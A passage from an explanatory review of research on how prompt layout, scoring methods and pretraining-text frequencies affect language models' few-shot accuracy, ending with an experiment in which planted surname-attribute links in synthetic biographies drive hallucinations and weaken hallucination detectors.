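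Sclar and colleagues also ran two larger searches, with 320 formats per task and one solved example for the LLaMA model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17.1 and a maximum of 88. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers scored them differently. Neither set is directly comparable with the results for ten formats, because the spread between the best and worst formats tends to grow as one tries more of them. The researchers estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks.

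The spread is also a poor guide to how a typical format performs. Across 500 formats, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4 points on the median task. Most users who pick a reasonable format will therefore get accuracy fairly close to the average, but a few will get far worse results without knowing it.

Even modest differences between formats can change which model looks better. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points in one format, the model that had trailed led by at least 2 points in a second format in 14% of comparisons. Both differences were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so random error can't explain most of them.

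No simple rule predicted which formats would work. Individually, the separator and the numbering style had the most influence, while capitals and the brackets around option numbers had almost none. Under the main scoring method, 11% of single format changes shifted accuracy by at least 5 points.

### One character between the examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates solved examples. They tried 30 characters, including the line break, comma, hash sign and question mark, on post-trained models.

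On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 16 to 29 points for four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Llama-3.1-70B was less sensitive to the separator than Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, but more sensitive on a test of common sense, where its gap was 40 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps were only 2 to 10 points.

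GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had the largest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". But it scored between 65% and 79% with 27 of the 30 characters, so a few bad separators account for most of the 46-point gap. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar pattern on the common-sense test, scoring 65% with "?" and between 79% and 82% with every other character. A question mark straight after an example's answer could make that answer look doubtful, so it may not be a neutral separator.

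Su and colleagues report that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU scores support this only if different models are allowed different separators. When Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B all used the same separator, Qwen led with 25 of the separator characters, Gemma with 5 and Llama with none.

Naming the separator in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's average score on the common-sense test from 52.2% to 77.8%. The model must already have learned much of what the test required, and its lower score probably came from difficulty identifying where each example ended.

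A second experiment supports this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a key among pairs listed in the prompt, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues estimated how much each token contributed to the output by removing tokens and measuring the change. The correct key's estimated contribution was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces.

### Layout, typos and rewording in newer models

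Many studies of "prompt sensitivity" combine changes of layout with changes that damage or reword the text. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues tested both kinds in *Brittlebench* (2026, latest version October 2026), and their results are detailed enough to separate the two. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and gave them to open models with and without solved examples, but tested two commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only without examples.

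Their padding test, which adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text, comes closest to changing only the format. The table shows each model's accuracy without examples on the unaltered questions, then how many points it lost when the questions were altered. For padding and rewording, the figure is the loss from the most harmful variant.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Padding, no examples | Padding, with examples | Typos, no examples | Rewording, no examples |
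|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 1.9 | not tested | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 0.8 | not tested | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 5.4 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 16.5 | 27.3 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 7.2 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 6.7 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 10.5 | 16.2 | 7.1 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 21.6 | 22.5 | 9.3 | none |

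Padding barely affected the two commercial models, and adding spaces slightly improved both. Their scores fell more when the text itself changed. GPT-5 did worst with typos, although Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, which probably lowered its scores. Claude's largest loss, 6.5 points, came from random runs of spaces, which can split words and so change more than the layout.

For most of the open models, by contrast, padding did more damage than rewording, and often more than typos. Quotation marks were usually the most damaging padding. Solved examples did not reliably reduce the damage. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B lost considerably more performance with examples than without, while Llama-3.3-70B lost less.

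Both commercial models date from 2025, so these results can't show how the strongest current models respond to layout. They also don't show whether GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have performed as well under changes to a few-shot prompt, where FormatSpread and the separator study found their largest effects.

A single change of any kind to the prompt also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks disrupted the ranking most.

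### Splitting the variance

Average accuracy can hide instability. If a new layout turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the average stays the same. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, and P is the version of the prompt. The first term, item difficulty, measures how much the model's accuracy varies from question to question. The second, the prompt effect, measures how often the model's answer to the same question switches between right and wrong across versions. If the model gets a question right in a proportion p of the versions, that question contributes p(1 − p) to this term. The contribution is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and largest, at 0.25, if it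 is right half the time.

The prompt effect made up roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A large share can mean that a model has few consistent failures, and not necessarily that most of its answers are unstable. Suppose a model always gets nine questions right and gets the tenth right in half of the versions. Its average accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The prompt effect is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, or 53% of the total, even though the result changed on only one question in ten.

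The split also combines every kind of change in the benchmark, including typos and added personas, so it doesn't measure the effect of format alone. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their estimate of the prompt effect includes any random variation between runs. They therefore treat that estimate as an upper limit.

### The case that scoring creates much of the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven post-trained models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared conventional scoring with that of a model judge. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and was used to check whether the response matched the reference.

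The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions was option ranking, which counts the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. This can go wrong when the model was about to write something else. For example, one of the templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that point may reveal little about which option it would have named.

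On ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% under option ranking, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the model judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more stable across templates, with the average correlation between pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Average scores also tended to be higher with the judge, which suggests that option ranking had underestimated models that could answer correctly. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scorer already checked whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. The problem therefore seems to be crude scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

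To check that the judge was reliable, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 600 answers for each benchmark. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, and a second model judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, in case recent models were simply better than those in earlier studies. It is a post-trained version of one of the models that Sclar and colleagues tested, and its standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge scored its answers.

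*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) provides further evidence that scoring matters, though its index may at first seem to suggest the opposite. The index measures the spread in accuracy across five templates that request the answer in different forms, such as plain text, labelled lines or JSON. Averaged over seven tasks, the spread was 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma-2-9B, 22 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

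Most of this came from answers that the scorer couldn't parse. With the JSON template, Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with a code marker that the instructions did not allow. The scorer could parse only 2.8% of Phi-4's replies, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves very little room for an answer in the template that puts reasoning first.

These templates aren't equivalent in FormatSpread's sense, because they require different outputs. The index mainly measures whether a model follows an output instruction. That matters to a developer whose software needs valid JSON, but the index is a poor measure of whether the layout affects the model's knowledge or reasoning.

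### How far the objection reaches

Hua and colleagues make a strong case about average accuracy in the setting they tested. Their templates varied the wording of the instruction and the labels of the options, and all of their models were post-trained. Only the MATH prompts contained solved examples. They therefore didn't test base models on few-shot prompts that differ only in punctuation.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. In the sample that the students marked, only 73% of the questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge but 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. This test is strict, because a single deviation is enough to fail it, and a model with low confidence in its answer may switch between right and wrong. Still, the models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling did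 not cause the changes. On a single hard question, a different template may well change whether the model answers correctly, even if its overall score would be the same.

The objection applies to FormatSpread to differing degrees. Sclar and colleagues scored the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models mainly by option ranking, the method that failed badly with Gemma-2. But their prompts included solved examples that showed how to answer, which made the model more likely to write one of the permitted answers next. Ranking should be more reliable in that setting, although they didn't check it with a model judge.

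The spread in the same study also depended on how answers were scored. With exact prefix matching, which counts an answer only if the model's output begins with the expected words, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy correlated with whether the model gave any valid answer at all, at 0.64 to 0.76 for LLaMA-2 and at least 0.93 for Falcon.

Which format scores better can depend on the scoring method. On the stereotype task, the model scored much higher without colons under option ranking. Under exact matching, what appears to be the same pair of formats gave 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without. The space before the answer may partly explain this difference. LLaMA's tokens usually include the space that precedes a word, so a prompt that already ends in a space can make the usual continuation less natural. Neither score is a straightforward measure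 of how well the model recognises stereotypes.

GPT-3.5's 56-point maximum deserves particular caution because it was measured by exact matching. The task had two choices, and the worst format scored 41%, which is below chance. At least one of the two formats used special characters for Roman numerals, so if GPT-3.5 replied with ordinary letters, the scorer would have marked a correct choice as wrong.

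The same task produced LLaMA-2-70B's largest gap between formats, 88 points, with 92% accuracy in the best format and 4% in the worst. Unreadable answers can't explain this gap, because option ranking always selects a permitted answer. In the worst format, the model must have given the wrong option the higher probability nearly every time. The ranking doesn't show whether the model would also have written the wrong option, but a judge of its full replies could determine that.

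Su and colleagues also used answer probabilities to score the open models in the separator study. Results from Hua and colleagues suggest that this understated the models' abilities. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% in the separator study but 83% under the model judge, and Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% and 90%. The prompts differed too, so scoring may not account for the whole gap. Su and colleagues scored GPT-4o on its written replies, but had to replace the standard answer extractor because it failed to read them correctly. Scoring error is a less likely explanation for the result of the lookup experiment, since the separator also changed how much the correct key contributed to the output.

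In Brittlebench, a correct answer counts only if the model puts it inside a specified tag. This probably explains some of the worst results. With solved examples and padding of quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below chance on benchmarks that mostly have four or five options. Missing tags are much less of a concern for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, because padding hardly changed their scores.

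Together, these comparisons show that the largest headline figures are unreliable estimates of lost ability. Small changes in layout still alter the probabilities that models compute and, for some models and tasks, the answer.

### Whether the sensitivity comes from pretraining

Meta pretrained LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B on the same mix of text, so if models do best with layouts that were common in their pretraining text, the two should tend to prefer the same formats. But when one format beat another in the smaller model, it also did so in the larger one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Many of the compared formats probably had nearly equal scores, and random error in those comparisons would hide some agreement. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a layout's frequency on the web determines how well it works.

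Su and colleagues counted separators in a post-training dataset. The line break accounted for 67% of occurrences among the five characters whose frequencies they give, and it was also one of the two best separators overall. They give no count for the other, the exclamation mark. The match is suggestive at most, because the dataset belongs to OLMo 2, a model from a different family.

After ordinary fine-tuning on a related dataset, Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score varied by only about 1 point across all 30 separators. Su and colleagues give no scores for the model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made it stable or it was stable already.

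Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a prompt's format from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before the model answered. The classifier chose among ten formats and was right at least 98% of the time on every task they analysed, so the format leaves a consistent trace in the model. Tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart also tended to have larger performance spreads. But the trace could come from tokenisation, pretraining or later training, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

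Format tests can show that a prompt's layout affects a model's output, but not that the effect comes from the pretraining text. To test that, researchers would have to count how often each layout occurs in the model's pretraining text and check whether accuracy rises with those counts. A stronger test would pretrain two otherwise identical models on the same documents in different layouts, then check whether they performed best with different prompt formats.

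## Comparing few-shot accuracy with counts in the training text

Some researchers have counted how often words and numbers appear in the pretraining text and checked whether models do better on the common ones. This requires text that the model's developer has published and a fast way to search it.

### How to search trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort it first. Infini-gram, a search engine for training text, uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows. For the text "to be or not to be", the list is:

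```
What follows             Starting word
be                       6
be or not to be          2
not to be                4
or not to be             3
to be                    5
to be or not to be       1
```

Sorting the list puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it, here the fifth and sixth, and gets two. It can find those rows by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

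Infini-gram's drawback is that its index takes up about six times as much space as the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, reduced this to 44% of the text's size with a compressed index. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and short queries take less than half a second. The tool matches raw characters, so a search for "24" also counts the end of "1924" unless the user adds a space in front.

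*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to search a model's entire training text for word-for-word matches with its response. The system works on OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, and finds matches in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem, and a line of its calculation appeared verbatim in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line or worked it out afresh. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output.

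Many developers keep their training text private, so researchers often have to use counts from other text. *Calibrate Before Use* and *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) both relied on Google's database of word sequences. Such substitutes may be reasonable, since counts can be similar across corpora. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents relevant to trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora. But, as with Michaelov and colleagues' word statistics, this similarity makes it hard to tie a model's behaviour to one corpus.

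### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

In the best-known study of this kind, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, a base model with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often numbers appeared in its training text, the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes from 22 sources, and how often terms appeared within five words of each other.

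For multiplication, they combined about 100 common numbers with every number from 1 to 50, in questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" Up to 16 solved examples came before each question. If a model has learned to multiply, it should hardly matter how often "24" appears on the web. Razeghi and colleagues measured how much it did matter with the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

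With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication problems correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on the ten or so most common numbers than on the ten or so rarest. It must therefore have scored at least 77.6% on the common numbers and at most 22.4% on the rare ones. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile.

| Task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
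|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 |
| Multiplication, written with "#" | 2 | 3.1% | 14.1 |
| Multiplication, written with "#" | 16 | 11.0% | 39.6 |
| Years to months | 2 | 21.8% | 58.0 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 4 | 96.7% | 2.9 |

For the arithmetic tasks, the gap is the difference in accuracy between problems whose first number is common in the training text and problems whose first number is rare. For the conversions, it is the difference between numbers that often appear near the unit of time and numbers that seldom do. In the "#" tasks, the model had to work out from the examples what "#" meant.

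Razeghi and colleagues point out that the gap usually grew as they added examples, and suggest that the model was relying on patterns in its pretraining text. Some of that growth is arithmetic, because low accuracy limits the size of the gap. A model that is right 3.1% of the time can't have a gap of more than about 31 points, even if all its correct answers involve the most common numbers. At 11.0%, the gap can be as large as 100 points. So the gap could rise from 14.1 to 39.6 points without the model relying more heavily on frequency.

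Converting decades to years is the exception. The gap was still 38.8 points with two examples, but it nearly disappeared with four and was zero with eight. This task only requires adding a zero to the number, and GPT-J seems to have applied that rule to rare numbers as easily as to common ones once the examples made the task clear. High accuracy does not fully explain the small gap, because an accuracy of 96.7% still allows a gap of about 33 points. Razeghi and colleagues add that they may have counted the wrong terms for this task.

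### Whether the arithmetic gap reflects a spurious association

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and some of the 77.6-point gap probably reflects easier arithmetic. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small and round numbers dominate web text. These numbers are also the easiest to multiply, and the most common tenth probably included some of them, such as 2, 5 and 10.

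Comparing numbers of similar size helps a little to separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24, which are close in size but not equally common. But that is only one pair, and 24 has more factors and more familiar multiples. A better test would compare many pairs of numbers that differ in frequency but are matched for difficulty. It would also have to allow for tokenisation. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which a leading model's arithmetic accuracy depended on how numbers were split into tokens.

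An accuracy gap unrelated to difficulty could still have causes other than a spurious association. A model trained on more examples of "24" may have memorised more of its correct products, or it may represent the number more accurately. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues found in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) that the precision of a model's number embeddings, the internal codes for its number tokens, explains a large part of its errors in elementary arithmetic. If rarer numbers have less precise embeddings, that alone could produce a gap.

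In all of these explanations, the model lacks something it needs for the rare numbers. A spurious association would instead push it towards a particular wrong answer. For example, a model might answer "What is 24 times 7?" with 365 because people write "24/7/365". Detecting such errors requires examining the wrong answers, but the performance gap depends only on the proportion of right ones.

Language models' accuracy at arithmetic still depends on how a problem is written. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) tested 13 models. Their median accuracy was 87.4% on problems written in numerals, 36.4% on the same kind of problem in English words, 17.9% in Spanish words and 6.8% in Italian words. This order would be expected if models do better with formats they saw more often in training, since people mostly write sums in numerals. But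 the comparison didn't use counts from the training text, so it doesn't replicate the GPT-J result.

It is unclear whether the gap persists in models that reason before answering. Writing 24 × 18 as 24 × 10 + 24 × 8 replaces a rare product with two more common ones, so reasoning could shrink the gap even if the model depended on familiar sums. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* that models prompted to reason step by step still relied heavily on what they had learned in pretraining. This makes a lasting effect of frequency plausible, but they did not measure one for arithmetic. A new test would need harder problems, because a model that gets nearly every two-digit product right can show almost no gap.

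### Counts and factual recall

Factual questions avoid some of these difficulties because their answers, like Dante's birthplace, can't be calculated. For each trivia question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They gave models four solved examples followed by the question. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and over 55% when around 10,000 did.

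The counts were rough, since only 33% of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Even so, how often the subject and answer appeared together mattered more than how often either appeared individually. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of the subject or of the answer no longer predicted accuracy. Exposure to each name individually therefore can't explain the whole effect.

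Kandpal and colleagues also considered whether questions about rare facts are just harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. However, the people had the relevant text in front of them, so this result shows that the questions were easy to understand but doesn't show how easy the facts were to remember.

The stronger evidence comes from changing the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues took 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted all the relevant documents from C4, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 when a question had lost many documents, and about as badly when the question had few to begin with.

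This is good evidence that the first model learned the answers from the documents, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The second model also had 30% less training, and a generally weaker model would lose most on questions that the first model could answer. Training a third model with the same amount of text removed at random would have separated the two effects.

But the pairing of Dante with Florence is true. Kandpal and colleagues' results explain why models fail to recall rare facts. They don't explain why models give one wrong answer rather than another. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) examines the wrong answers. Kang and Choi again used GPT-J and the Pile, with questions from LAMA and no solved examples.

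In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For instance, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, the correct answer, in 1,744. It also gave Tokyo (43 documents) instead of Kyoto (14) as the place where Yutaka Abe died. The paper's example of Toronto as the capital of Canada is hypothetical.

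These errors look much more like the Petrov case than anything in the arithmetic results. The proportion also rose steeply as the right answer appeared less often with the subject, from 0% of errors when it was the most frequent answer to 95% in the rarest group. Most of that rise is built into the measure, because no wrong answer can appear with the subject more often than the most frequent one, while almost any will appear more often than one of the rarest.

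The overall figure of 38% is more informative, but it leaves 62% of the errors unexplained. It also needs a baseline, because a model that chose wrong answers for another reason, perhaps because they were common words, would sometimes pick one that co-occurred more often with the subject than the correct answer did.

Co-occurrence is often a good guide to the right answer. Kang and Choi tested a rule that picks whichever candidate answer appears most often with the subject. When they limited the candidates to answers of the right type, the rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. GPT-J may not have followed the rule, though, since it could have got different facts right.

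More capable models may be less likely to give a wrong answer that is common on the web. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) describes tests in which models were asked for the identification code of a concept in a formal catalogue. Accuracy rose with the number of web pages that showed the code and the concept together. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash made mistakes, they tended to give codes that are common on the web, but GPT-4 did not. The counts came from the web at large, so the link to each model's own training text is an assumption.

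### Familiar wording and better prompts

None of these studies directly addresses prompt format. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) is the closest attempt to connect pretraining text with the choice of prompt. They hypothesise that a prompt works better when similar wording appears more often in the model's training text.

They first searched for 108 prompts for AGNews in the training text of OPT, an open model from Meta. Only nine appeared there word for word, too few to analyse. So they measured perplexity instead, which is how surprising a model finds a text:

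perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A prompt's perplexity is 10 if a model gives every token in it a probability of 10%, and 2 if the model gives every token 50%. Gonen and colleagues wrote a few prompts for each task, generated about 100 more by paraphrase and translation, and compared each prompt's perplexity with the model's accuracy when using that prompt. A negative correlation between the two supports the hypothesis.

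| Task | OPT (175 billion parameters) | Bloom (176 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotion | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |

In OPT, the relationship is strong for AGNews, moderate for DBPedia, weak or absent for Emotion, Newspop and CoLA, and slightly reversed for film reviews and tweets. In Bloom, it is strongest for Newspop, close to zero for film reviews, and not reversed for any task. On this evidence, familiar wording often helps, but it is not a general explanation of why prompts differ.

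Comparing the two models weakens the case further. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts, the ones most familiar to each model, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate prompts.

On average, the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the handwritten ones by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, although Bloom lost 12.5 points on AGNews.

This evidence leaves three gaps in the link between pretraining and format sensitivity. Perplexity is measured on the finished model, so it shows that some text is predictable to the model but not which training text made it predictable. The prompts contained no solved examples, so the results don't measure few-shot accuracy. The prompts also differed mostly in wording, whereas FormatSpread keeps the wording fixed and changes the layout.

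Gonen and colleagues did find one effect of punctuation. In word translation, prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and worked better. In OPT, the correlation between perplexity and performance was weaker among the prompts with quotation marks (−0.28 to −0.38) than among all prompts (−0.44 to −0.48), so the marks account for part of the overall relationship. They may help because they are familiar, or because they show the model where the word begins and ends.

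### Years and verb tenses in OLMo 2

A model's predictions about grammar can be matched more closely to its own training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year a model treats as the present. It used prompts such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the model gave a higher probability to the past tense ("was", "were") or to the present and future ("is", "are", "will"). The model's implied present is the first year for which the past tense is less likely.

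OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, the second on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled texts from both stages and counted matches in two ways. The strict count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the verbs. The loose count included any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs.

| Source of the implied present | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
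|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact-phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

When the text changed, the models and the counts moved forward together. Across the years 1950 to 2050, the models' predictions matched the exact-phrase counts more closely than the same-sentence counts, with a cross-entropy of 0.34 to 0.36 against 0.61 to 0.78. So the models had learned something more specific than which words share a sentence.

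The association also seems to depend on the digits of the year. When the prompt named an event without its date, such as the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, the models favoured the past tense even for future events. When the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model's internal representation of one year with that of another, the predicted tense changed to match the substituted year.

This useful association becomes spurious when a user specifies a different date. Van Adrichem and colleagues post-trained the smaller model to use a stated year, then tested it with 351 different years. It repeated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When the stated year was 2041, the model gave the year as 2041 but still began to favour the present and future tenses at 2024. Even the best of the larger models from other developers, Qwen3.5-27B,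 matched the tense to the stated year in only 53.3% of cases.

Few studies of text that researchers did not write come as close as this one to establishing all three links. The counts show the regularity in the text, the internal swap shows that the model learned it, and the stated-year test shows that it can override the prompt. The main weakness is in the first link, because the two stages differ in much more than their dates. The test also concerns verb tense, so it doesn't show that similar associations cause swings in few-shot accuracy.

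### Corrupting repeated patterns in the text

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, altered real training text to find out where few-shot ability comes from. Web pages seldom contain lists of solved examples, but they often contain phrases that follow the same template. Chen and colleagues call a pair of such phrases a parallel structure. For example, one passage in the paper contains "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "Infant mortality in 2013".

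To find these pairs automatically, they trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether it became better at predicting the last token of the later one:

strength = log p(last token) after the step − log p(last token) before it

A large increase suggests that the two phrases follow the same pattern. In the strongest pairs, Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token, then continued GPT-2's pretraining on the corrupted text. As a control, they corrupted the same number of randomly chosen tokens. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing "fly" to "flew", with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

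The table gives average accuracy in points above guessing for the three larger models:

| GPT-2 parameters | Clean text | Random tokens corrupted | Parallel structures corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Chen and colleagues found that corrupting parallel structures cut few-shot accuracy by an average of 51.1% across four model sizes, while corrupting random tokens cut it by 1.5%. Exact repetition explained only part of the drop, since accuracy still fell by 37.9% when they left repeated phrases intact and corrupted the other parallel structures.

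The models had become worse at learning a task from the prompt, but they could still do the tasks after fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on 128 examples of each task, the largest model scored 62.4% if parallel structures had been removed from its training text and 62.1% if random tokens had been removed instead.

Counts and accuracy may be correlated because some third factor, such as difficulty, affects both. Here the researchers chose which text to change, and the control shows that the amount of damage did not cause the result. The experiment is therefore causal evidence that a feature of the training text affects few-shot performance.

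The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary pretraining. The models had already been pretrained on clean text, and the random tokens may have actively trained them to rely less on earlier patterns. A model that had never seen parallel structures might behave differently. The models and tasks were also much simpler than those in use today.

The experiment explains a useful ability and does not directly test a spurious association. However, a tendency to continue earlier patterns could also contribute to majority label bias and recency bias. If it does, corrupting parallel structures should weaken those biases too, but Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy. The structures they found include patterns of punctuation and line breaks. Corrupting only those patterns and then running FormatSpread would test whether a model's sensitivity to layout comes from its pretraining text.

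## Training on planted links between names and facts

Researchers can get past the limits of counting by writing the training text themselves and choosing how strong its association is. Wang and colleagues did this with surnames, in an experiment much like the Petrov example.

### Twenty thousand invented biographies

They generated 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They then linked surnames to particular attribute values, such as one birth city. With probability ρ (rho), a person received the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the program picked a value at random from the whole list. If there are K possible values:

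P(linked value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ) / K

With 100 possible cities, a surname would predict the birth city 1% of the time at ρ = 0, 50.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 90.1% at ρ = 0.9.

The pretraining text described each of the first 10,000 people using 50 templates. One passage states that Gracie Tessa Howell was born in Camden, New Jersey, and studied biomedical engineering. The models then learned a question-and-answer format from examples about 5,000 of these people. Wang and colleagues left the other 10,000 people out of the biographies so that they could later test the models on people they had not seen.

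Every biography describes its subject accurately, so the models had no false statements to repeat. The researchers also know that the link exists in the text, because they put it there.

### Confident answers about people who do not exist

Wang and colleagues asked the models for the birthplaces of people who were not in the training text, some of whom they created by changing the middle names of people in the biographies. The only correct response was "I don't know", so any city was a hallucination. As ρ rose, the models more often gave the city linked to the surname. This shows that the models learned the link and that it affected their answers, at least for people absent from the training text.

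The researchers then tested five methods of detecting hallucinations. One was perplexity, two measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and one used a score computed from the attention heads. The fifth was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. They evaluated each method mainly by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

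Some of the detectors worked well at ρ = 0. A model can then give a known person's city a high probability, but it has no basis for preferring one city for a stranger, so it should spread its probability across many cities. By ρ = 0.9 most of them had become unreliable, because the surname was enough to produce a confident answer for strangers too. The linear probe also got worse, so the problem was not confined to the output probabilities.

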